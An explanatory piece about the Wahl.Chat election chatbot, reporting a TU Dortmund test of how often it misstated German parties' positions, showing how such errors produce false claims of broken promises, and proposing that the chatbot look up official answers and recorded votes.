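The chatbot Wahl.Chat compares parties' statements with their votes in the Bundestag. It also answers questions about party programmes and uses news reports to assess whether a promise is realistic. According to the Technical University of Munich's article *wahl.chat*, five students built it for the 2025 German election. More than 150,000 people had used it by a few days before the election.

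This design works only if the chatbot reports the parties' statements accurately. According to TU Dortmund, 25 percent of Wahl.Chat's answers in a test conflicted with the parties' own, and about 6 percent were the exact opposite.

Even the smaller figure could create many false accusations. Suppose a party has voted in line with 90 of its 100 stated positions, and a chatbot reverses six of the 100 at random. On average, 5.4 positions that the party kept will now look like broken promises. The chatbot will report about 15 broken promises, and more than a third of them will be its own mistakes.

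Developers can avoid many of these errors by having the chatbot look up the party's official answer and the recorded vote instead of generating them from memory. On the voting age, it could show the candidates' answers, the split in the party group and exactly what parliament voted on. The language model would then only have to explain the difference, and users could check both sources.
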